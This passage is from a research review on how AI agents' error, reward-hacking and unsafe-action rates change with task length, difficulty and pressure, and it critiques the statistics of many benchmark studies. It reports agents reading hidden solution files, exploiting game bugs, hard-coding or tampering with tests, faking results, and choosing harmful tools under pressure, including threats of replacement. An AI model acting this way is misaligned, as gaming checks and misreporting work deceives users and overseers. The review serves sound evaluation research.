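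The proof shows that any $k$ of at least $\beta$ can produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable distribution of frailty. If $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, the hazard within tasks could be falling ($k = 0.8$), constant ($k = 1$) or rising ($k = 2$), and testing more tasks would not reveal which. A $\beta$ above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard, but no value of $\beta$ can establish that the hazard falls. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in frailty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a shape parameter of 0.53, slightly below the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

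Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent fails by chance or consistently fails certain tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted under independence.

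In Zhao's model, this agreement between runs determines $k$. Two runs of a task accumulate twice as much hazard as one, so the chance that both succeed is

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour, two runs would have a 50% chance of both succeeding on a 30-minute task with a constant hazard, a 42-minute task with $k = 2$, or a 19-minute task with $k = 0.6$.

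Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any agent. The estimates suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes on METR's newer task set. This result is fragile, because the estimates suggested a rising hazard for none of the ten when the analysis kept only tasks with measured human times.

The same method would work for misbehavior if researchers ran each task several times and recorded which runs contained a violation. If only 2% of runs contain one, however, they would need many pairs of runs, because two independent runs of a task with that rate would both contain a violation in only 1 of 2,500 pairs on average. Even a few repeated violations on the same task would therefore be informative about frailty, but most studies could not estimate $k$ precisely.

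### The same steps in a longer task

Even repeated runs can't by themselves show the hazard within a task, because each task in METR's data has only one length. To infer it, we have to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and proves that final results alone typically can't reveal its most worrying failure, in which the early steps are harder when the task is longer.

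An experiment can test the assumption directly. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning switched on, chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt contained a starting value $x_0$ and two lists of numbers, and each step used one entry from each list:

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Accuracy was lower in the longer version for 65 problems and higher for 17.

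Three further experiments with new problems gave the same result. One used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in a 96-step task than in a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B's extra errors occurred mostly near the end of the steps common to both task lengths. In one of the repeats, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

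The longer tasks here require the model to compute more values and put longer lists in its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, list length mattered more. Doubling the length of the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens. With the long lists, asking for 48 values instead of 24 changed accuracy by only 1.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, list length accounted for about half of the effect. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write more reasoning, so either the harder lookup or the longer reasoning could have lowered its accuracy.

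The experiment also shows that the hazard rises within runs, at least for some of the problems. If the hazard were constant or falling, a single run would complete all 48 steps at least as often as two separate runs of the same problem both complete the first 24. In the first experiment, single runs completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than that. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

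The experiment tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic problem, without tools, so the size of the effect may differ greatly for agents. But the design would work well for studying misbehavior. A researcher could place the same chance to cheat at step 20 of a 24-step task and at step 20 of a 48-step task. Extra chances to cheat could not explain a difference at that step, because both versions offer the same chances up to that point.

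### Success rates on longer tasks

Two larger studies varied task length more broadly. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in a total of 23,392 runs. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. It was about the same, 52.1%, on longer tasks.

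Between the shortest and longest tasks, a partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes often need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. If the hazard per tool call were the same in both fields, the hazard per minute of human working time would therefore be higher for these software tasks.

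Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the constant-risk law predicts. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long, which gives a predicted success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, and the observed rate was 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better on these tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 63% of them, compared with a prediction of 30%. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which they treat as twice as long as the shortest, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. Both multiples are probably too low, since a 30-minute task takes a person six times as long as a 5-minute one, and larger multiples would lower the predictions further.

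If the error rate at each step stays the same, positive correlation between errors leaves more runs clean, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. Suppose a run has two steps, and each goes wrong in 10% of runs. If the errors are independent, 81% of runs are clean. If they always occur together, 90% are. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.5% each, independent errors leave 61% of runs clean, and perfectly correlated errors leave 99.5%. *Beyond pass@1* instead attributes the supposed faster decline to positive correlation, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong again. Its appendix derives an upper limit on success that falls as the correlation rises, but the case of perfectly correlated errors contradicts that limit.

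A run counts as containing an error once the first one occurs, so the agent's later behavior can't change the result. Success can therefore fall faster than the constant-risk law predicts only if the per-step risk of a first error is higher at later steps or in longer tasks generally. Khanal and colleagues report some evidence that it is higher in longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 the share rose from 2% to 11%. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but it fits better with longer tasks being harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiment. Part of the increase may also be an artifact of how the tasks are divided. Every task has three to six subtasks, so the first subtask of a long task probably involves more work.

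In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) set the number of steps exactly, using synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. The study covers nine models, four kinds of task and 10,664 runs. The constant-risk curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

But the averages over these combinations follow a very different curve. The mean reliability per step was 0.61, which would give a success rate of $0.61^8$, or 2%, over 8 steps and practically zero over 100, whereas the paper's projections are 42% and 24%. Those figures are probably averages of many separate curves, in which a few combinations with almost perfect reliability continue to succeed long after the others have failed. Similarly, in the pooled results for the tasks without tools, each doubling of the number of steps lowered the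 log-odds of success by only 0.44, while any single constant risk would lower them by at least 0.69. Differences in risk between cases, known as frailty, can thus make pooled results look inconsistent with a constant hazard even when one describes most of the individual cases well.

Mittal also argues that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But this average appears to include steps after the first error, when the agent may be working from a wrong value. With a constant hazard of 5% and no recovery, the share of correct steps in a 30-step run would still fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten.

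The study's one task with real tool use provides better evidence. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of 2 and 4 nodes and succeeded on 87% of chains of 8. A constant risk per node would give 76% on chains of 16, but the model succeeded on only 13%. The reported rates suggest about 15 runs for each length, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

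Mittal attributes the decline in success to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because success fell faster when agents saw only a shortened history. But a shortened history may lack something the agent needs, so this result doesn't show that longer text is harmless. In Zhao's experiment with Qwen3-8B, longer text caused most of the harm.

### From errors to violations

These studies measured task errors, but risk accumulates differently for violations, most obviously because an agent can repair an error. An agent that writes a faulty line of code at step 30 can correct it at step 50 and still succeed, but if it emails a customer's private data to an outsider, it can't undo the leak. A law under which one bad step spoils the whole run therefore suits violations better than errors.

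*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) used this property to model violations step by step. Its model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The chain has five states: safe, mild risk, elevated risk, critical risk and violated. The state depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used and whether it could still reverse its actions. A run that enters the violated state stays there.

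They recorded 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, with an average of 8.3 steps per run. They estimated the chances of moving between states from 285 of these runs and kept the other 72 for testing. From the safe state, a run stayed safe at the next step 54% of the time and moved to mild risk 32% of the time. From mild risk, it moved to a violation at the next step 13% of the time. The current state alone predicted the next one correctly in 75% of cases, and adding the two preceding states raised this to 84%.

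The violation rate varied enormously with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |

The overall rate of 52% is not representative of any of these groups. Pooling them even made mild risk look more dangerous than critical risk, with a 46% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 30%. This is partly because mild risk occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each kind of task, higher risk levels led to more violations.

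Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of their model, in which runs never end and every state eventually leads to a violation. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs finished without one. Another serious weakness is that the labels depend on which tools the agent used and not on what its emails contained, so an agent that removed all the personal details before sending a summary could still count as a violator. The labels also don't show whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. The rates are better evidence of the way risky sequences of actions build up than of how often agents misbehave.

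Another difference is that chances to misbehave are unevenly spread over a run. In an arithmetic chain, an agent can make an error at every step. It can cheat only where cheating is possible, for example when a test fails or when it writes its final report. If each opportunity $j$ has its own risk $\varepsilon_j$, the misbehavior rate is

$$m = 1 - \prod_j (1-\varepsilon_j).$$

A 200-step run with two opportunities to misbehave, each with a 5% risk, has a misbehavior rate of about 10%. Adding 200 steps of copying files leaves the rate at about 10%, whereas a constant risk per step would predict about 19%. The number of opportunities would therefore be a better measure of length for a misbehavior curve than the number of steps, if researchers could identify the opportunities in advance.

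Many opportunities for misbehavior may come early in a run. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety test for agents, examined 170 unsafe runs by 12 models, and in 93 of them (55%) the first unsafe act came within the first two turns. This doesn't give a hazard rate, because the sample leaves out the safe runs. The hazard at turn 5, for instance, is the number of runs with their first unsafe act at turn 5 divided by the number that reached turn 5 without one, including those that stayed safe to the end. The hazard can also seem to rise even if no run has become riskier, because some runs finish early and those still going at turn 50 may be mostly the ones in trouble.

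*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) avoided this problem by giving every run the same maximum of 20 steps. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each step, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. Across 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models, agents took the smaller reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. If the risk had stayed at 6.2% per step, they would have taken it in 72% of runs. After the first step, the risk averaged only about 0.7% per step.

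This drop may again reflect frailty, because the data combine eight models and 64 sets of instructions, some of which told the agent to act as a child who craves marshmallows. The most impatient agents would give up first and leave the patient ones behind. To account for known differences, Bogdanov and colleagues fit the hazard $h_i(t)$ of run $i$ at step $t$ with

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{T}\beta.$$

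Here $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall freely. $X_i$ contains the model and the instructions, and $\beta$ gives their effects. The regression doesn't account for hidden differences between runs. Taking the smaller reward is permitted, so it isn't misbehavior, but the same regression would work for violations, with one row of data for each step up to the first violation or the end of the run.

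The reasons agents gave for taking the reward also changed over time. Agents cited impulse or craving in 43% of early cases but only 16% of late ones. In the late cases, the most common reason was weighing costs and benefits (42%), and fatigue had risen to 20%. These are the agents' own accounts and may not be the real causes. If the real causes also differ between early and late in a run, a test that uses only short runs would miss some of them.

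Finally, one event can make another more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this by having models keep a running total over many turns and replacing a chosen share of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for very large models that were almost perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. An agent that has hacked one test might similarly be more likely to hack the next. That would raise the number of violations per run but not the misbehavior rate, because a run with one violation already counts as misbehavior.

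Honest errors raise the misbehavior rate when they lead to violations. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck at each step and misbehaves only once stuck, when it has a 2% chance per step of faking a result. It will misbehave in 0.4% of 10-step runs and 24% of 100-step runs, so making the run ten times longer raises the rate more than fiftyfold. The log-odds rise by an average of about 1.3 per doubling of run length, nearly twice the 0.69 that a constant per-step risk adds while misbehavior is rare. The extra steepness comes entirely from the time it takes to get stuck, since a stuck agent's chance of faking a result is the same at every step.

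## Cheating on harder and longer tasks

An agent that fakes results only when it gets stuck will cheat more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Several research groups have tested whether real agents do this, mostly by measuring reward hacking. The most informative experiments make a task harder without changing the ways to cheat, because if both change at once, either could cause a rise in cheating.

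### Harder tasks with the same ways to cheat

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text-based games and a simulated file system that offered two ways to cheat. One was a hidden file containing the solution, and the other was a bug in the game's source code that let players break the rules. Software flagged any run in which the agent read the file or used the bug, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had cheated.

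Each of the three games had five difficulty levels. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where players move a stack of disks between pegs, the number of disks rose from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, the number of random moves used to scramble the board rose from 5 to 50. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 runs. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

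Ten runs per level are too few to show the shape of any one curve. An agent that cheats 30% of the time could easily cheat in one to five of its ten runs. The curves' common direction across models and games is stronger evidence. The games also differ in how well they separate difficulty from length. A tower of three disks takes at least 7 moves and a tower of seven takes at least 127, so the harder version gives agents more chances to cheat. In Wordle, the harder version allows fewer guesses, so a longer game can't explain any increase in cheating there.

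The standard prompt told agents to win but didn't say that the other files were off limits. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes open a file out of curiosity, but they also quote reasoning in which models recognized what they were doing. For example, o3 called its plan for the Tower of Hanoi cheating.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) made a similar comparison on more realistic work, such as building data pipelines and searching server logs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. The available exploits were the same in both. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones, respectively. Thaman interprets this as a threshold effect, in which safety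 training seems to suppress cheating only as long as the honest solution is manageable.

But the hard versions also took longer. The median honest solution needed 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard versions. The last column of this table shows the cheating rates we would expect for these longer runs if the risk per call stayed constant.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, predicted from run length alone |
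|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

For the models that cheated most, run length alone predicts roughly the increase that Thaman found. Cheating rates for the six models that rarely cheated on standard tasks all rose by more than run length predicts, but their low starting rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3 runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, and a true rate of 2.6% would predict 4.9% on the hard versions, more than the observed 3.9%. Chance is less likely to explain the excess in all six models. The prediction is also rough because it uses tool-call counts that are medians over successful honest runs.

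The hard versions raised o3's cheating rate by 7.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by 3.3, but in log-odds the increase was larger for DeepSeek-V3 (1.9, compared with 0.6 for o3). A model that puts tasks and agents on a common scale, with difficulty adding the same amount to every agent's log-odds, would fit these results poorly unless the low starting rates are very inaccurate.

### Longer tasks

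Thaman also varied task length directly, using chains of one to seven steps in which each step needed the output of the previous one. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off.

The jump at length five depends on what the fifth step requires. An agent can check its own work in the first four steps, for instance by counting the records it produced, but the fifth is the first step that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. A smooth curve fitted to chains of up to four steps would therefore have missed the increase. The sample is small, with only five chains of each length per model. The average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five cheating chains out of 65.

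A long run can also be a series of tasks with a shared memory. Roth and colleagues had three models each complete 20 runs of ten Wordle games, remembering the earlier games in each run. Agents often played several games before they first read the solution file. Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again in later games.

Frailty alone could produce this pattern only if some series contained cheating in nearly every game, and then the first cheat would usually come in the first game. The first cheats came late, which suggests that something changed during the series. Most likely, the agent found the file and remembered where it was. If a user gives an agent ten jobs in one session, cheating would therefore cluster in a few sessions.

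In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR reports cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on much longer tasks, those that take people more than 8 hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes this figure. METR also concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. The 16% can't show how steeply cheating rises with task length, because that would require the same figure for shorter tasks, and cheating's share of successes also rises when honest successes become rarer.

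A later METR evaluation gives a clearer sign that cheating is concentrated in long tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
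|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The agent cheated in every run of several long tasks, so METR had no data for those tasks after excluding the cheating runs. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capability. Anyone trying to separate capability from propensity would have the same problem, since nobody knows whether the agent could have solved these tasks honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

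A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks. The model cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which contains AI research problems, and it cheated in every run on one of those problems.

The ratio of 43 is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty on cheating. RE-Bench tasks may be harder, but METR offers two other explanations. Agents working on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of doing so, and the two suites used different agent software. METR also searched for cheating differently in each suite. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, it relied on a language model to pick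 out suspicious runs for review.

The longest tasks are in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as porting a large program to another language. Across 1,300 runs, none of the 13 combinations of agent software and model completed more than 30% of its attempts. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs, but no exploit earned a passing score.

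This doesn't conflict with METR's 16%, because the two figures measure different things. Desai and colleagues count attempts in all runs, starting with actions such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. METR counts cheating among apparent successes, and by that measure the rate in *SWE-Marathon* would be 0%. Desai and colleagues also made cheating difficult by having an agent search each task for ways to pass without doing the work, then fixing any it found before accepting the task. All their tasks are very long, so the 13.8% can't show how cheating changes with length.

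### Code size and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report the steepest relation between cheating and task size, but their measure probably includes a lot of honest failure. They gave coding agents 30 programs to write. The smallest was a parser for a data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest was an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. The measure is

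$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap.

The main result is that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points over the whole range of task sizes. The reported $R^2$ is 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points and calls it growth in "the gap", without mentioning the percentile. The average gap also grew with code size, but Zhao and colleagues give no slope for it, so neither figure can be taken as the growth in a typical run's gap.

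A program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it is unfinished or has bugs. If every pair of features had the same small chance of an honest mistake, larger programs would fail more hidden tests even if no agent cheated.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the hidden tests add no requirements. The specification already requires every combination of features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. An agent whose program passes only the visible tests has therefore scored well without doing what the user asked for. This definition of reward hacking is reasonable and doesn't depend on the agent's intent, but it covers honest failures as well as misbehavior, because a program can fall short of its specification without the agent knowing.

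Zhao and colleagues' own inspection of the programs suggests that honest failures are common. In the clearest case of cheating, an agent wrote a C compiler that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Even here, the agent had first written a genuine compiler, but the search program that ran the agent discarded it because it scored lower on the visible tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. They write that this agent was not deliberately reward hacking.

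Other results in the paper also suggest that the gap mostly measures ability. Weaker models had larger gaps. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations are hard to program. They also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, without any exposure to their tests. It had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs.

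Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that such gaps can include honest mistakes as well as cheating. They gave three commercial coding agents short programming problems, hid some of the tests, and reviewed the suspicious solutions by hand. On problems with fair tests, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest mistakes, three used shortcuts that worked for only some inputs, and two were clear reward hacks. Measuring the gap can also miss cheating, because some agents wrote the expected answers into their code but still failed the visible tests. The programs in *SpecBench* are far larger, which leaves more room for honest mistakes.

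An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint with *SpecBench* varied the length of the run but kept the tasks the same. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics processors. Some programs ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. The gap between the share that ran faster in isolation and the share that also sped up training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Harder tasks can't explain this growth, since the tasks didn't change. But speeding up one part of a system often fails to speed up the whole, so programs that ran faster only in isolation aren't necessarily cases of cheating.

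### Pressure and impossible tasks

Hard tasks might also lead to cheating by putting an agent under pressure. Roth and colleagues tested this with three versions of the prompt. In the first they told the agent to win, in the second they added rewards for winning and punishments for losing, and in the third they said that another model would replace the agent if it failed. The differences were small, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure. Instructions had a clearer effect. All five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when forbidden to use hacks, although some cheating remained.

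*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect of pressure. Agents were given simulated tools in four areas of serious risk, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, and could complete each task with a safe tool or a harmful one. The pressure came from six sources, including deadlines, scarce resources and threats to the agent's continued operation. Averaged over models, the rate of choosing the harmful tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it.

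The two designs differ in whether an honest agent can succeed. In the games, an agent under pressure can still win by playing well. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool returns an error every time the agent uses it correctly, so the agent has to choose between the harmful tool and failure. Pressure to succeed may matter much more in that situation. Sehwag and colleagues also explicitly warn the agent about the harm the harmful tool would do, whereas the standard prompt in the games doesn't mention the solution file. The pressure differs too, since Roth and colleagues changed only a few sentences at the start, while Sehwag and colleagues used many levels of intensity. Nobody has varied both pressure and the chance of honest success in the same experiment, which would show whether pressure matters more when the honest route is blocked.

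Small details of the scenario can matter as much as pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless name but kept its function and the warnings the same, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A difference in cheating between easy and hard tasks could therefore come partly from how obviously wrong the available shortcuts look.

*EvilGenie* compares solvable tasks with nearly impossible ones. Of its 154 problems, 145 had fair tests. The other nine had tests that contained errors or accepted only one of several correct answers, and some of these were almost impossible to pass honestly. The three commercial agents hard-coded expected answers in 4 of 435 runs on the fair problems (0.9%) and in 9 of 27 runs on the unfair ones (33%). Nine problems is a very small sample, and hard-coding a correct answer to satisfy a bad test is less serious than faking a solution,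 but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models for a state that builds up before cheating. The researchers had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story to derive a measure of how badly a task seems to be going. The measure rose when they told the model that its fix had failed more times, but not when they raised another number in the same sentence.

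They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, which an agent can pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the measure rose from 3.8 to 6.1 over the ten turns before the agent first tampered with a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2. The level alone didn't predict cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which others cheated.

They also changed the state directly. On one task, moderately reducing the internal signal lowered Qwen's cheating rate from 97% of runs to 39%. The agent still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On a second task, strengthening the signal raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%. These experiments suggest that an impossible task doesn't by itself determine whether an agent cheats, and that repeated failure can make the same agent more willing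 to cheat.

Most of the evidence for this comes from one model. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar but weaker rise on the impossible tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in honest failures as in runs with cheating, so it couldn't predict which would occur. Reducing Qwen's signal very strongly also stopped the cheating, but only because the agent began to misread failed tests as passed.

### Why difficulty might lead to cheating

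These studies suggest three main explanations. An agent may cheat because it can't succeed honestly, because a longer or harder task offers more openings for cheating, or because cheating takes much less work than the honest solution. All three could be true at once, but each has different implications for which tasks are risky.

If agents cheat when honest success is out of reach, how often they cheat should depend on the gap between a task's difficulty and the agent's ability. The unfair problems in *EvilGenie* and the blocked tool in *PropensityBench* support this. Gabor and colleagues also found that newer and more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on the same problems. They warn that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks, which they couldn't detect with a fixed set of problems.

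Ability doesn't explain the differences between models from different developers or with different training. In Thaman's study, o3 solved 87.9% of the standard tasks and cheated on 11.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 76.1% and cheated on 0.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same base model, but R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated on 13.9% of tasks, while V3 cheated on 0.6%. Ability therefore better explains why one agent cheats more on some tasks than on others than why different agents cheat at different rates on the same task.

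Some results contradict the claim that agents cheat more on harder tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was lowest, at 16.3%, on a classification task with no signal to learn from, where honest work should have been hopeless. The judges' instructions may partly explain the low rate. Agents often read the hidden answers on this task, but the judges counted this as hacking only if the submitted solution used them.

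Cheating in *BAITBENCH* also fell as datasets grew. This may not count against the idea that larger tasks lead to more cheating, because more data can make an honest machine-learning solution easier to find. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct counter-evidence, having found less hacking on a harder benchmark. However, it mainly concerns how models learn to cheat in training, and Zhao and colleagues summarize its main result as cheating in 1% of the training examples can lead to widespread cheating later. Benchmarks also differ in ways other than difficulty, such as how easily a habit learned elsewhere carries over to them.

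Agents also cheat less when they have fewer openings. When Thaman protected the grading files and added checks between steps, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the tasks had not become easier. The close match between run length and cheating for models such as o1 also fits this explanation, if each additional tool call brings a similar chance of finding an exploit.

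Another experiment by Roth and colleagues provides the best evidence on how the difficulty of cheating affects how often agents cheat. They kept Wordle the same but made the solution file harder to access over six levels. At the first level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the last, the file was encrypted and buried among many others. Cheating fell as the file became harder to access. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run at the first level and never at the other five. A capable agent might get past such obstacles more easily, so the effect of difficulty probably also depends on the agent.

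A model of misbehavior can include all three explanations. Let $\varepsilon_j$ be the chance that agent $i$ cheats at opening $j$, given that it has not cheated before:

$$\ln\frac{\varepsilon_j}{1-\varepsilon_j} = \alpha_i + \lambda\,(c_j - \kappa_i) + \gamma\,(w_j - v_j).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the agent's general tendency to cheat, and $c_j - \kappa_i$ is again how far the task exceeds the agent's capability. The new last term compares the work left on the honest route, $w_j$, with the work needed to cheat, $v_j$. As before, combining the risks at all the openings gives the misbehavior rate for the run.

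These explanations can produce nearly the same rate of cheating per run, so that rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them. With two openings and a 5% risk at each, as in the earlier example, the agent cheats in about 10% of runs. Doubling the number of openings raises the rate to 19%. Keeping two openings but making the task hard enough to raise the log-odds at each by 0.7 increases the rate to 18%. In the first case, removing the additional openings would undo the increase. In the second, the agent has become more likely to cheat at each opening, and probably would be on other hard tasks too.

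To separate the explanations, researchers need to record each opportunity to cheat and whether the agent took it, and to vary the task's difficulty independently of how much effort cheating takes. Roth and colleagues varied both in Wordle, using five levels of difficulty and six levels of hiding the file, but in separate experiments. Combining them would give 30 versions of the game. With 30 runs of each version, as in their experiment on hiding the file, that would take 900 runs per model.

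## Unsafe actions with more turns and more tools

Agents also take unsafe actions that aren't cheating, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider or making a payment above a set limit. Studies of these actions mostly vary how long an interaction lasts or what the agent can access. They usually count an action as unsafe whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule, so the rates they report include careless mistakes as well as misbehavior.

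A longer interaction can raise the unsafe rate by increasing the agent's exposure, meaning the number of chances it has to act unsafely, or its propensity to act unsafely at each chance. Suppose a user asks an office assistant for a confidential report up to three times. If the assistant has a 5% chance of sending it each time, it will send the report in 14% of runs, and the increase from 5% comes from exposure alone. If the first two requests raise the chance to 20% on the third, the rate is 28%, because the assistant's propensity has increased as well.

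### Longer conversations with an adversarial user

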